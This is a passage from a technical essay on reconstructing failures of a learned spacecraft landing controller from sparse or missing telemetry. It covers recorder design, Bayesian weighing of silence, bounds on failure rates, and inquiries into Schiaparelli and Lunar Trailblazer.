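Packet size also affects how much data a crash destroys. If the lander collects 1,000 bytes before sending a packet, it takes 11 seconds to fill one at 704 bits per second, so a crash could destroy the last ten seconds of data even if the radio worked until impact. Smaller packets reduce this loss but use more of the link for addresses and error checks.

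The lander's residual alarm misses a slowly growing sensor bias, so a recorder that saves data only after an alarm would save nothing about it. Recording continuously avoids this, and the recorder overwrites the oldest samples only when its memory is full.

### What to send at eight bits a second

Eight bits a second is a realistic rate for an emergency link. JPL gives about 7.8 bits per second for commands sent to Mars Polar Lander through its low-gain antenna, although that was for receiving rather than sending. At eight bits a second, one 704-bit sample takes 88 seconds. The lander could instead send a summary each second:

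| Bits | Content |
|---|---|
| 3 | Status code, such as normal, residual alarm, sensors disagree, low power or computer restarted |
| 1 | Controller in command (policy or fallback) |
| 1 | Direction of the latest residual |
| 3 | Size of the largest residual in the last two seconds, in one of eight bands |

The bands should have edges at the values that matter, which for the lander are 0.5 m, the largest push the designers modelled; 1.09 m, the limit of the proof; and 1.5 m, beyond which even constant full thrust fails. Four more edges between them make eight bands. Much narrower bands would mostly capture sensor noise. With the two-second window, losing one message does not hide the largest push.

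The direction of each push is worth recording with one bit. Steady pushes of 1.3 m to one side take the lander 5.91 m from its target. If the pushes alternate from side to side, they nearly cancel and the lander touches down within 0.8 m of the target. The bits that record size would be identical in both cases.

Ten such messages could show that the wind exceeded the proof's limit and that the fallback took over at second 2, but not whether the policy had computed its commands correctly, so the lander should still store the full samples on board. A real link would also need some of its capacity for error checks, and the messages might have to be less frequent.

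### Getting the evidence out

No single way of preserving evidence works after every kind of failure.

| Method | After a crash | After a power failure | In a wrong attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the most important data first | Data received earlier are safe | Data received earlier are safe | Fails if the antenna needs accurate pointing |
| Simple radio tones | Tones received earlier are safe | Tones received earlier are safe | Often work through a broad-beam antenna |
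| Delayed relay through another spacecraft | Data already on the relay are safe | Data already on the relay are safe | Often works if the relay is near and the beam broad |
| Protected recorder | Works if the memory survives and somebody can recover it | Keeps anything in permanent memory | Unaffected |
| Radar, telescope or camera elsewhere | May locate the wreckage | Unaffected | Unaffected |

With radio tones, the vehicle sends one of several agreed frequencies, each with a set meaning such as "parachute open". If there are 256 tones to choose from, each one carries eight bits. Receivers can detect a steady tone even when the signal is too weak for ordinary telemetry, because they can average it over several seconds. The false alarm at Stanford is a reason to agree on a distinctive sequence of tones beforehand.

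A plain carrier, the radio signal without any data on it, gives much less information. It shows that the transmitter has power and that the signal can reach Earth, and small shifts in its frequency reveal the vehicle's speed towards or away from the receiver. But operators may detect a carrier and still be unable to help the vehicle. NASA reports that Lunar Trailblazer's operators could see its carrier during a four-hour period but could neither receive telemetry nor send commands, because the radio had restarted with the wrong settings. They had already prepared the commands to turn its panels towards the Sun. When the radio restarted correctly, the probe ran out of power within five minutes.

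A relay protects data from the vehicle's destruction, provided the relay survives. The two probes that accompanied Mars Polar Lander were to send their data to an orbiter, which would store the data in its camera's memory until it could forward them to Earth. The lander's main relay was a different orbiter, which NASA lost ten weeks before the landing. The lander still had a second relay and a direct link to Earth.

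Protected recorders suit drones, aircraft and returning capsules because people can retrieve them. On Mars, a recorder is useful only if a radio survives to transmit its contents. Engineers designed the rear sections of the two probes to withstand an impact deceleration of 60,000 times Earth's gravity, but they received no signal from either probe.

A recorder should also keep the sequence of events, not just the last fault. After Lunar Trailblazer's first loss of signal, which lasted about 12 minutes, the last fault in its stored telemetry was in the connection to the radio. The investigators think the power supply had reset and cut off the radio, so this fault was probably a consequence of the real problem.

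Outside tracking works even if the vehicle transmits nothing. Radar can follow its path, and a telescope can sometimes detect tumbling from changes in brightness. An orbiting camera may find the wreck, as one did for HAKUTO-R but not for Mars Polar Lander. These instruments are best for establishing the outcome, but they cannot recover the policy's inputs, so onboard records are best for explaining what happened.

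### When the controller causes the silence

A controller that steers a vehicle also points its antennas and solar panels, so a bad command can cut off the data that would show its effects. Djebko and colleagues' list of critical failure modes for the InnoCube satellite included an attitude in which it could neither send nor receive. They also warned that fast rotation could interfere with communication. In practice, the communication blind spots caused little trouble because the link was stronger than expected and operators could command a different attitude.

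A satellite with a narrow-beam antenna loses contact at smaller pointing errors. If it loses contact at 10 degrees off target, a policy that spins it at 20 degrees per second, InnoCube's safety limit, ends contact in half a second. With one sample a second, the operators might not receive any readings from the failure.

Contact is lost more slowly when power runs out. A sign error made Lunar Trailblazer's safe mode point the solar panels away from the Sun, and the battery drained over the following hours. Records from the last minute before contact was lost would show an empty battery but not the command that turned the panels away, so the recorder needs to keep data covering at least as long as the battery can last without charging.

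Another reason outcomes do not go missing at random is that a policy that holds a satellite steady also keeps its antenna pointed at Earth. Failed runs are therefore more likely than successful ones to leave gaps in the records.

Designers can make a failure less likely to cut off contact by giving the vehicle a broad-beam transmitter that works in almost any attitude. They can also include the antenna's direction in the monitor's safety limits, and have the vehicle send its status summary as soon as the antenna starts to drift, while the signal can still get through. Operators should calculate beforehand when contact ought to end. If they expect to lose contact with the lander ten seconds before touchdown but lose it fourteen seconds before, they have reason to suspect a fault, even if every reading they received was normal.

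## Working out what happened from partial evidence

If the lander falls silent four seconds early, a dead thruster, a strong wind or a broken radio could be the cause. Engineers diagnose such a run by working out what each possible cause would have left in the records and comparing that with what they have. They usually follow seven steps, and return to an earlier one when new evidence arrives:

1. Put every observation on one timeline.
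2. List the possible causes.
3. Replay the policy on its recorded inputs.
4. Reconstruct the vehicle's path from all the measurements together.
5. Estimate the disturbance that would explain the residuals.
6. Simulate onward from the last contact.
7. Simulate what the fallback, or some other change, would have achieved.

### The timeline and the possible causes

The timeline includes sensor readings, commands, alarms, the end of the signal, and anything other observers saw or heard. Engineers convert all the times to one clock and subtract each radio signal's travel time, which is several minutes for a spacecraft at Mars. They also mark the gaps, because the crucial event may have happened in one. The order of events can rule out a cause. If the lander's residuals rose two seconds before its measured thrust fell, the loss of thrust was not the original cause.

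Before studying the records closely, engineers should write down what they would expect the records to show for each possible cause, because people can make almost any record fit a favourite explanation afterwards.

| Possible cause | What it would leave in the records | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Residuals unrelated to the commands | Residuals that rise and fall with the commands |
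| Sensor | Readings that differ from an independent sensor's | Agreement with a sensor that works differently |
| Actuator | Measured thrust that differs from the command | Thrust that follows the command |
| Policy | Correct readings, followed by an unsuitable command that replay reproduces | A good reference controller also fails from the same state |
| Software | A restart, or commands that replay does not reproduce | A matching replay and no restarts |
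| Radio | Normal onboard records after the signal ends | Radar or a camera shows the vehicle off course |

Two causes may also have acted together, and the real one may be missing from the list.

### Replaying with corrected inputs

A replay that reproduces the recorded commands rules out a computing fault, but the commands may still have been bad. Engineers can find out why by changing one input at a time. Suppose the lander's position sensor reported an error of 3 m when a camera showed a true error of 1 m, and the policy commanded a correction of 0.6 m. If the policy commands 0.2 m when given the camera's figure, the sensor caused the excess. If it still commands 0.6 m, the cause is the policy or another input.

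Engineers can use the recorded readings to test a change only one step at a time, because a different command would have put the lander somewhere else and the later readings would no longer apply. To follow the change further, they have to simulate the whole closed loop, which requires an estimate of the disturbances.

### Reconstructing the path and the disturbance

During a flight, the onboard software can estimate the vehicle's position only from readings it already has. After it, investigators can also use the readings that came later, a technique called smoothing. A standard method, the Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoother, makes two passes through the data. The forward pass predicts each state from the previous one and moves the prediction towards the new reading, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the prediction and the reading are. The backward pass revises each estimate using the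 later ones.

Suppose the lander's records show an error of 1 m at last contact and 2.8 m two seconds later, but the reading in between is missing. A forward prediction in still air gives 0.8 m for the missing second. But an error of 0.8 m would shrink to 0.64 m a second later, so pushes must account for the other 2.16 m:

0.8 × (first push) + (second push) = 2.16 m

If the pushes vary independently around zero, the most likely pair is 1.05 m and 1.32 m, and the smoothed error for the missing second is 1.85 m. If the wind was steady, both pushes were 1.2 m and the error was 2.0 m. A single gust of 2.16 m in the second interval fits the two readings equally well. The smoothed estimate for a gap therefore depends partly on assumptions about the disturbance, which investigators should state.

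A complete record leaves much less doubt. If ten residuals average 1.3 m, and the position sensor's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the 95% interval for a steady push is about 1.24 to 1.36 m per second.

Knowing only where the lander came down leaves far more. Suppose a camera finds it 5.91 m from the target, and the last telemetry showed 1 m. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | First residual | Later residuals |
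|---|---|---|
| Steady push of 1.3 m per second | 1.3 m | 1.3 m each |
| Gust of 5.8 m in the last second | 0 | 0, then 5.8 m |
| Dead thrusters and a steady push of 0.49 m per second | 0.69 m | Rising to 1.57 m |
| Position sensor starts reading 6.5 m too low | 6.5 m, towards the low side | 0 |

The wind in the third row is within the range the designers modelled. The camera shows whether the lander met its requirement, but the residuals are needed to tell whether the weather or the hardware caused a failure.

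Engineers can also train a network to estimate disturbances from recorded motion, but the network's errors then become another possible explanation for what happened, as they did in Coursey and colleagues' work with a drone.

### Causes that leave the same record

Even residuals may not be enough to identify the cause. Dead thrusters leave a residual of 0.2e, where e is the error, twice that of the half-strength thruster. At an error of 5 m, this is 1 m, the same residual that a steady push of 1 m per second leaves. The residuals differ at an error of 2 m, where dead thrusters leave 0.4 m and the push still leaves 1 m.

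With the same sensor noise as before, a single residual has a standard deviation of about 0.26 m. When the error is 2 m, a residual of 0.4 m is therefore about 16 times as likely with dead thrusters as with the push. When the error is 4.5 m, the expected residuals are 0.9 m with dead thrusters and 1 m with the push, so one measurement is hardly enough to distinguish them.

More data do not always help to establish what happened. A lander with dead thrusters in still air stays 5 m off target. A lander with working thrusters also stays there if the wind pushes it 1 m away each second and the control loop moves it 1 m back. Both give the same position readings, so an hour of readings would distinguish them no better than ten seconds.

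The two landers would behave very differently if the wind or the thrust commands changed. If the wind dropped ten seconds before touchdown, the lander with working thrusters would come down 0.54 m from its target, and the one with dead thrusters would come down 5 m away. The full-thrust fallback would bring the first lander to within 4 m of its target even if the wind continued, but would have no effect on the second.

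While operators still have contact, they can get more evidence by moving the target line and watching how the lander responds. For example, they could move the line 3 m towards the lander, reducing its error from 5 m to 2 m. A second later, the error would be 2.6 m if the thrusters work and a wind is blowing, but still 2 m if the thrusters have failed. Operators can't do this in a silent run, so the lander has to record its measured thrust.

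### Simulating onward and testing what would have helped

To simulate what happened next, engineers run the closed loop from the last reconstructed state under each cause they have not ruled out, varying the unknown quantities within the assumptions made for that cause. This gives a range of endings for each cause, which they can compare with later evidence such as when the signal stopped or where the wreck lies.

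They can then change one thing and run the simulation again. In the earlier calculations, the lander ends up 4.58 m from its target if the fallback takes over at second 2 in a wind of 1.3 m per second. But if the wind is known only to be between 1.24 and 1.36 m per second, the distance ranges from about 4.0 to 5.2 m. There is roughly a 6% chance that the lander would still have exceeded its 5 m limit, so it is too strong to say that the fallback would have saved it.

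Removing one cause at a time also shows when a failure had more than one. Suppose the lander has half its normal thrust, meets a steady wind of 0.9 m per second, and lands 6.2 m from its target. With full thrust in the same wind, it would have landed 4.1 m away. With half thrust in the modelled wind of 0.5 m per second, it would have landed 3.6 m away. Either change alone would have prevented the failure, so naming only the wind or only the thruster would be misleading.

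### How much silence proves

Sometimes silence is the only evidence. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate what it is worth:

odds of failure after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence after a failure ÷ its probability otherwise)

Suppose engineers put the chance of a failed landing at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. They guess that the lander would miss its planned contact time with probability 0.9 if the landing failed, and with probability 0.1 if it succeeded, for instance because the antenna broke. Silence at that time multiplies the odds of failure by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which makes them even, so the chance of failure rises to 50%.

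Now suppose they also find a warning sign that is six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one, such as contact ending four seconds early. The odds of failure become 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. All these numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Chance of failure beforehand | Chance of silence after a failure | Chance of silence otherwise | Chance of failure given silence | After the warning sign as well |
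|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 86% |
| 2% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 16% | 52% |
| 30% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 79% | 96% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% | 77% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.02 | 83% | 97% |

The chance of silence without a failure is often the easiest of these guesses to improve, since operators can check their own equipment. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) reports that the team behind Escapade, a pair of Mars probes launched in November 2025, expected a signal within one to three hours and heard nothing. The ground antennas were pointing in slightly the wrong direction. The team corrected this six hours after launch and found both probes. If ground faults account for half of the 0.1 in the lander's example, ruling them out raises the chance of failure from 50% to about two-thirds.

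If the lander is silent at a second planned time, the second silence adds almost no evidence, because an antenna that was broken at the first attempt is still broken at the second. Multiplying the odds by 9 again would count the same evidence twice and wrongly give a probability of 90%.

The warning sign, early loss of contact, may also be common among silent runs that landed safely, because a faulty antenna could cause both the early loss and the later silence. If early losses occur in 30% of silent failures and 25% of silent successes, they should multiply the odds of failure by 1.2 instead of 6, which makes the chance of failure 55% instead of 86%.

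Engineers can use the same rule to compare causes, but any cause they leave off the list has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. They should therefore reserve some probability for "something else", especially when they suspect an unmodelled disturbance. Nobody can calculate how well an unknown cause fits the evidence, so the main sign that a cause is missing is that every listed cause fits poorly.

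### What a diagnosis must report

A diagnosis should report which causes the evidence excludes, which remain, and what observation would distinguish the remaining ones, because someone who has to decide what to change needs more than the single most likely cause. For the lander stuck at 5 m, engineers might write that replay excludes a computing fault, that wind and dead thrusters both remain possible, and that measuring thrust would distinguish them.

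After the final flight of Ingenuity, NASA's small Mars helicopter, images showed the damage but left several possible causes. The helicopter stopped communicating as it landed. Its operators regained contact the next day, and images that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades. In JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World*, the helicopter's first pilot, Håvard Grip, says that several scenarios fit the available data. The team considers the most likely one to be that the ground had too little visible texture for the navigation system.

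Two larger investigations show how much engineers can learn with such methods. Neither vehicle had a learned controller, but the investigators also had to decide between possible causes using limited data.

### Schiaparelli, a lander that believed it was underground

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to test a Mars landing. On 19 October 2016 it hit the surface at about 150 metres per second. It was due to send its full records only after landing, so investigators had to rely on the 8 kilobits per second that it transmitted during the descent. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, the report of ESA's inquiry, gives this timeline:

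| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:42:22 | Lander detects the atmosphere |
| 14:45:23 | Lander triggers its parachute |
| About a second later | Rotation exceeds the gyroscope's limit |
| 14:46:03 | Front heat shield drops away |
| 14:46:19 | Radar switches on |
| 14:46:49 | Lander releases its parachute and rear shell |
| 14:46:51 | Thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | Thrusters stop, about 3.7 km up |
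| 14:47:22 | Signal ends |
| 14:47:28 | Estimated impact |
| 14:48:05 | Planned landing |

The lander swung rapidly back and forth as its parachute inflated. When the rotation exceeded what the gyroscope could measure, the sensor set a warning flag that stayed on for too long. While the flag was on, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate. The resulting estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

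The radar later measured the distance to the ground correctly, but the software combined this distance with the wrong orientation and calculated a negative altitude. The software detected that the radar and its own estimate disagreed, but its designers had planned only for radar faults, so it did not check the orientation. It released the parachute and stopped the thrusters after three seconds.

The investigators first considered whether a faulty sensor or real rotation had caused the extreme reading. They tested the sensor under similar shocks and found no sign of a fault. They also checked the reading against accelerometer data from the flight. The sensor unit sat away from the lander's centre of gravity, so any rotation also produced an acceleration there, and the rotation they calculated from that acceleration matched the gyroscopes. The two instruments were not fully independent because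 they were in the same unit, but it is hard to imagine a fault that would make them agree by accident.

The investigators next asked whether a broken part had caused the rotation. Telemetry from before and after the parachute opened showed no sign of one, and two reviews of the manufacturing records found no defect that would explain the rotation. The investigators concluded that a broken part was "most likely" not the cause. Their caution is appropriate because a part can fail without leaving a record.

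That left the parachute itself. The lander's simulator omitted the way a parachute's open area pulses at supersonic speeds, so this was clearly an unmodelled disturbance. The inquiry found that this pulsing could by itself explain the rotation, but it also listed gusts, sideways movement of the canopy and uneven inflation as main contributors and did not determine how much each contributed. Force sensors in the parachute lines, or a camera pointed at the canopy, could have helped to distinguish their effects.

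The investigators also found that the software handled the direction of rotation wrongly when the gyroscope reached its limit, but this bug had not caused the crash. Tests after the flight showed that the long-lasting flag would have produced a huge error whatever the direction.

The length of the flag mattered. The project believed it lasted 15 milliseconds, which would add less than 3 degrees of error at the gyroscope's limit of about 187.5 degrees per second. An error of 165 degrees takes almost 0.9 seconds to build up at that rate. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded with a 15-millisecond flag, and that nobody would then have discovered the other weaknesses, including the poor parachute model.

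The inquiry also believed that the lander might still have landed after the error by using the radar to work out which way was down. This is plausible, because the lander had about 85 seconds between opening its parachute and releasing it, but the inquiry did not conclude that the method would have worked.

In *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (2018), Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues rebuilt the module's whole path from the live telemetry. The onboard software had used a wrong estimate of the module's orientation to convert the acceleration readings before transmitting them. The team reversed the conversion using the same wrong estimate, which cancelled the error. For the one second when the gyroscope was at its limit, they interpolated the rotation and increased its assumed uncertainty a thousandfold.

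Plasma had also interrupted the telemetry for 57 seconds. The team bridged this gap with the changes in position, speed and orientation that the onboard computer had calculated during it. They then tried 10,000 starting states and kept those that gave sensible speeds, altitudes and times for the known events. A Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoother combined the average of these with the radar data. The standard deviation of the altitude fell from 7.8 km when the heat shield dropped away, before the radar was working, to 39 m at the end of the reconstruction. The north-south position remained uncertain by more than 10 km because the radar could not measure it.

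Aboudan and colleagues finally shifted the path by about 1 km to match the impact site in photographs from orbit. The match is therefore not an independent check of the position, although the shift was reassuringly small.

To estimate the wind, the team simulated the descent in still air, compared the simulated sideways acceleration with the reconstructed one, and added wind until the two nearly agreed. This gave two layers of wind of up to 20 metres per second, about twice what a climate model predicted. Denser air and a stronger headwind can produce the same drag, so the team had to assume that density changes more gradually with height than wind does. The uncertainty in the lander's reconstructed speed was also at least 20 metres per second. The lower layer is more convincing because the radar independently showed the lander tilting by 22 to 28 degrees as it passed through.

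A free-fall simulation from the last reconstructed state gave an impact 33 seconds later, at about 14:47:18. The signal lasted until 14:47:22, so this is at least four seconds too early. The simulation left out air resistance, the short thruster burn and the last few seconds under the parachute, all of which would have delayed the impact.

### Lunar Trailblazer, a probe that left little telemetry

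NASA's review of the Lunar Trailblazer Moon probe is dated August 2025, and NPR reported its findings in February 2026 after obtaining it through a freedom of information request. The review lists 15 faults and other events between the launch and the final loss of power. The evidence for them varies considerably:

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Safe mode turned the solar panels away from the Sun | Telemetry, a wrong sign in the stored commands, and a ground test of which way the panels turned |
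| The probe responded four times to excess voltage that did not exist | A wrong limit in the software, which a specialist had corrected on paper |
| The processor was too busy to run some tasks | Indirect signs in data from several minutes earlier |
| The power supply reset and cut off the radio | Inference from the last stored fault, supported by similar resets before launch |

The first two findings are the strongest because engineers could check the software on the ground. The ground test before launch had recorded which way each panel turned on command, and a review showed that the software commands were written for the opposite direction. During testing, the team reported that the two panels turned in opposite directions to each other, but closed the matter with a note that the commands allowed for this. Nobody ran a complete test with the final software.

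The review board concluded that the team could have recovered from any one of the faults, given enough time, but not from the combination. This is the same kind of claim as the one about the lander with half its thrust in a strong wind. The board based its conclusion on documents and interviews with more than 50 people, so it deserves less confidence than the result of a simulation that removed each fault in turn.

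The last telemetry and radar data from 2 March 2025 suggested that Lunar Trailblazer was spinning slowly with little power, according to *NASA Continuing Efforts to Contact, Command Lunar Trailblazer* by IPAC, the Caltech centre that operated the mission. After contact ended, observers on Earth continued to track the probe's position and spin with optical and radio telescopes. NASA used these observations to predict when sunlight might reach the solar panels, so it extended its attempts at contact from mid-June to early July.

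Tracking could not show whether the batteries, radio or propulsion system still worked. JPL's *NASA's Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends* (2025) reports that the team could not fully diagnose the probe without two-way communication. The review explains well how the probe lost power, but does not establish its condition during the following months without contact.

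## Estimating reliability with missing outcomes and deciding on further use

Even a careful diagnosis leaves some silent runs unexplained, and operators still have to decide whether to fly the controller again. Suppose the lander's policy has controlled 20 descents. Operators saw 16 succeed and one fail, and the other three ended in silence.

### Counting the runs nobody saw

The easiest option is to drop the runs with missing outcomes, which leaves one failure in 17 runs, a rate of 5.9%. With so few runs, the true rate could be much higher. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 25%, because a policy that fails 25% of the time would still have a 5% chance of failing at most once in 17 runs.

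This calculation assumes that silent runs fail as often as the others. The economist Charles Manski worked out what one can conclude without any such assumption. He split the overall rate into two parts:

failure rate = (share seen × failure rate among those seen) + (share silent × failure rate among the silent)

For the lander, the first part is 17/20 × 1/17, or 5%. The silent runs make up 15% of the total, and their failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the failure rate across all 20 runs is between 5% and 20%. If all three silent runs failed, the policy failed four times in 20, and the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 40%.

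The gap between Manski's bounds equals the share of silent runs, so flying more often does not close it. With 2,000 runs in the same proportions, the bounds would still be 5% and 20%, although the upper confidence limit would fall from 40% to about 21.5%. A better transmitter would help more, because fewer runs would be silent. To show with 95% confidence that the policy fails in at most 10% of runs, a team needs 46 runs if it sees every outcome and one run fails. It needs 89 if three other runs are silent and it counts them as failures.

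Doubtful successes need to be treated like silent runs, because a lander's own estimate can wrongly indicate a landing, as the loss of HAKUTO-R showed. If two of the 16 successes are supported only by the lander's estimate of its own position, the upper bound rises from 20% to 30%.

### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

Operators often know something about why a run fell silent, and each assumption they can defend narrows the range.

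| Assumption about the silent runs | Failure rate in the record | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% to 20% | Always |
| They fail as often as the others | 5.9% | The silence had nothing to do with the descent |
| They fail at least as often as the others | 5.9% to 20% | A failed landing can also break the radio |
| At most half of them fail | 5% to 12.5% | Operators know how often the radio fails by itself |
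| The proof covers two of the three | 5% to 10% | Other instruments show that wind, sensors and thrusters stayed within the proof's assumptions |

The assumption in the third row is usually the easiest to believe, but it only raises the lower bound. To reduce the upper bound, operators need evidence about the radio to show that a missing report often doesn't mean a failure.

Finding out what happened in particular runs is better than assuming something about all of them. Suppose a ground antenna was closed during one silent run for maintenance booked weeks earlier. Operators can fairly drop that run. If a camera then finds another silent lander within 5 m of its target, the record has 17 successes, one failure and one silent run. The bounds become 5.3% and 10.5%, and the upper limit falls from 40% to 30%.

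Only a lander that landed safely can report late, so a run that is still silent after a week is more likely to have failed than one that is silent on the first day. Operators who began by assuming that silent runs fail as often as the others therefore cannot keep that assumption while they wait. Engineers who want to keep flying can also find a harmless explanation for almost any silence, so the team should agree before the flight which causes of silence count as unrelated to the landing.

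### What a change does to the record

The 20 runs cover one version of the policy on one lander design. If engineers change either, they have to work out which runs still count.

Replay can settle this for a small change. Suppose the new version adds a single rule, which increases thrust when the residual exceeds 1 m. Engineers feed the recorded inputs to the new version and find that it gives exactly the recorded commands in 12 of the 16 successful runs. The lander would have followed the same path in those runs, so their results carry over. In the other four successes and the failed run, some commands differ, and the inputs recorded after the first difference no longer apply. The recordings of the silent runs stop too early to show whether the commands would have differed.

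The new version's record is therefore 12 successes and eight unknown outcomes. Manski's bounds on its failure rate are 0% and 40%, and the upper confidence limit is about 61%. The new version may well be better, but the evidence for it is weaker. The 12 runs that carry over are also the calm ones, in which the rule did not act.

Retraining changes most of a network's weights, so hardly any command stays exactly the same. Engineers can still keep some runs if they bound the difference between the old and new commands. Suppose a verifier shows that the commands differ by at most 0.05 m in every state near the recorded paths. In the lander's simple loop, this moves the touchdown point by at most 4.46 × 0.05 = 0.22 m, so every run that passed by a larger margin still counts. A policy that has learned to handle a new disturbance will probably differ by more than 0.05 m in the conditions that matter.

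Changes elsewhere in the vehicle need the same care. The 16 successes still count after a new transmitter is fitted if it doesn't affect the descent, but a new flight computer can change timing and rounding. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that European guidance for aircraft requires an impact analysis after any change to the computer that runs a network, so earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

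### Why fixing one failure says little about the next

Suppose the engineers trace the failed run to a crosswind of 1.2 m per second and add such winds to the training, and the new policy then lands safely in a simulation of the same descent. They might want to remove the failure from the record, which would lower the upper limit for the 17 observed runs from 25% to 16%.

This would be a mistake even if the repair works perfectly. The failed run showed that the lander sometimes meets something the designers left out of their model. The repair deals with the crosswind but doesn't change how often the lander will meet something else they left out. It can also cause new faults, as the fine-tuning by Hè and colleagues did.

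I. J. Good developed a method, from an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation is of a kind never seen before. That chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If the crosswind was the only unmodelled disturbance in the 17 observed runs and occurred once, the estimate is 1/17, or about 6%. Retraining the policy leaves this estimate unchanged because it doesn't alter the weather or the hardware.

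The estimate is crude because it rests on a single event. It covers only disturbances that operators would recognise, and a new disturbance will not always cause a failure. But it addresses the right question. Testing with a disturbance that engineers kept out of the retraining also gives some evidence about new disturbances, while another test with the crosswind gives almost none.

### Building a safety argument

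A safety argument links a claim about the vehicle to the evidence for it and states every assumption it relies on. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to build such arguments by combining tests, proofs and runtime protection, but they list how to combine the evidence as an unsolved research problem. For a system as simple as the lander, engineers can at least see which evidence covers which part of the claim.

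The table assumes an error of 1 m at last contact and a steady push in the worse direction.

| Steady push per second | What protects the lander | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.09 m | The policy, as the proof shows | The model of the lander is right and the thrusters work |
| 1.09 to 1.34 m | The fallback, if it takes over by second 2 | The alarm fires, the handover works and full thrust is available |
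| More than 1.34 m | Nothing with this handover time | Operators do not fly in such winds |

Simulated tests cover some of what this table leaves out, such as weak thrusters, biased sensors and late commands. Monitoring shows whether the residuals in a given run stay within the range assumed in the argument. Each kind of evidence is most useful where the others are weak, so another million simulated descents in light wind would add very little, because the proof already covers light wind.

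Real runs test the argument as a whole. Suppose the engineers had calculated a failure rate of 0.1%. The chance of seeing any failure in 17 runs would be 1.7%, so the failure that operators saw would strongly suggest that something in the argument is wrong. If they had calculated 5%, the same failure would be unremarkable. Engineers therefore need to write down the predicted rate before the runs begin.

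The argument also has to change when the system changes. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the stated assumptions under version control, along with the model, its training data, the conditions of use and the evidence from operation.

### Evidence that fails together

An argument with four kinds of evidence can be much weaker than it looks if they share a source of error. Suppose that simulated testing and the proof each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If they miss faults independently, only 1% of faults escape both. But if both use the same model of the thrusters, and errors in that model cause half of each one's misses, about 5.3% escape both, even if the remaining misses are independent.

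Even in careful work, successive tests can rely on the same model and so miss the same errors. Before their flight tests, Konatala and colleagues tested their learning controller in a desktop simulation, then as generated code, then on a computer running in real time. All three stages used the same aircraft model, which the team translated into faster code for the last stage. Its aerodynamics started from those of a related aircraft, the Citation 500. Other researchers had corrected the model with flight data, so it was probably a good one, but agreement among the three stages could not reveal an error in it, and only tests on the real aircraft could.

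In flight they also lowered the flaps and landing gear, which changes how the aircraft responds, as an indirect test of whether the controller could adapt to a failure. This provides real evidence about a large change without damaging the aircraft. The pilots can also reverse the change, which they could not do with most real damage.

To find shared assumptions, engineers can strike out one assumption at a time and see how much evidence is left. For the lander this gives:

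| If this is false | These lose their support |
|---|---|
| The thruster model is right | Training, simulated tests, the proof, and the deadline for the fallback |
| The position sensor is accurate | The policy's commands, the monitor, the fallback, and every success judged from telemetry |
| Weather records describe the landing site | The disturbance bound, and the decision to fly on a given day |
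| The list of hazards is complete | The choice of tests, alarms and recorded signals |

More evidence of the same kind doesn't help with any of these. Each needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same assumption, such as measurements from a real thruster or a second list of hazards written by outsiders.

### The dispute over numbers

Engineers disagree about whether anyone should put a probability on disturbances that nobody has identified.

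Those in favour of estimating the chance of loss point out that a decision to fly already implies an estimate. An operator who risks a lander worth 100 million dollars for a result worth 20 million is acting as if the chance of loss is below about 20%. Stating the figure lets others challenge it. It also helps a team decide whether to spend its money on a second sensor or a stronger thruster.

Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to do this without assuming too much. Suppose that engineers are 90% confident, from their proof and tests, that a policy fails in at most 0.1% of runs. They don't say how the remaining 10% of probability is spread over higher failure rates, so the method assumes whatever spread makes failure on the next run most likely. Before the first run, the worst case is a policy that always fails, and the chance of failure on that run could be as high as 10.1%. After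 20 successful runs, the policy can't be one that always fails. The worst case is now a policy that fails about once in 20 runs, and the upper bound on the chance of failure on the next run falls to 0.29%.

The objection is that the answer depends largely on the first judgement. Starting with 50% confidence instead of 90% raises the bound almost fivefold, to 1.4%, and no observation made before the flights could show which figure was right. The method also assumes that the next run will resemble the last 20, but an unmodelled disturbance may make it different.

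The method also handles missing outcomes badly. If the engineers count even one run with a missing outcome as a failure, the bound jumps to 100%. This happens because their 90% could all belong to policies that never fail, and a single failure rules those out, leaving only the 10% about which they made no claim. They need further assumptions to get a useful answer.

Engineers who reject such numbers argue that estimating a probability requires either repeated trials or a complete list of possibilities, and that neither is available for unknown disturbances. Their best example is the Space Shuttle, whose risk was at first greatly underestimated. They would rather rely on wide margins, a fallback and limited exposure. A margin of 1.09 m per second does not depend on how often strong winds occur. If operators fly one lander at a time, keep people away from the landing site and stop after any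 surprise, they can lose only one lander before they reconsider, even if the policy is certain to fail.

However, these engineers also use numbers, but leave them unstated. Someone who accepts a margin of twice the modelled wind, but would have refused one of 1.2 times, has judged how often the wind exceeds each. The failure rate of new rockets on their first few launches can also inform an estimate. It is a poor guide to any particular lander, but a better starting point than an estimate of zero.

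Limited exposure seems to me the strongest part of the sceptics' case, but it works only where one loss is bearable, and it does not protect the first crew.

Both sides can agree that a calculated failure rate is more useful for refusing a controller than for approving one. If modelled disturbances cause failures in 8% of runs and the operators can tolerate 5%, they can refuse the controller at once, since unknown disturbances are unlikely to make it safer. If the calculated rate is 0.1%, they know only that the modelled part of the risk is small, and they still need margins and a fallback for the unmodelled part.

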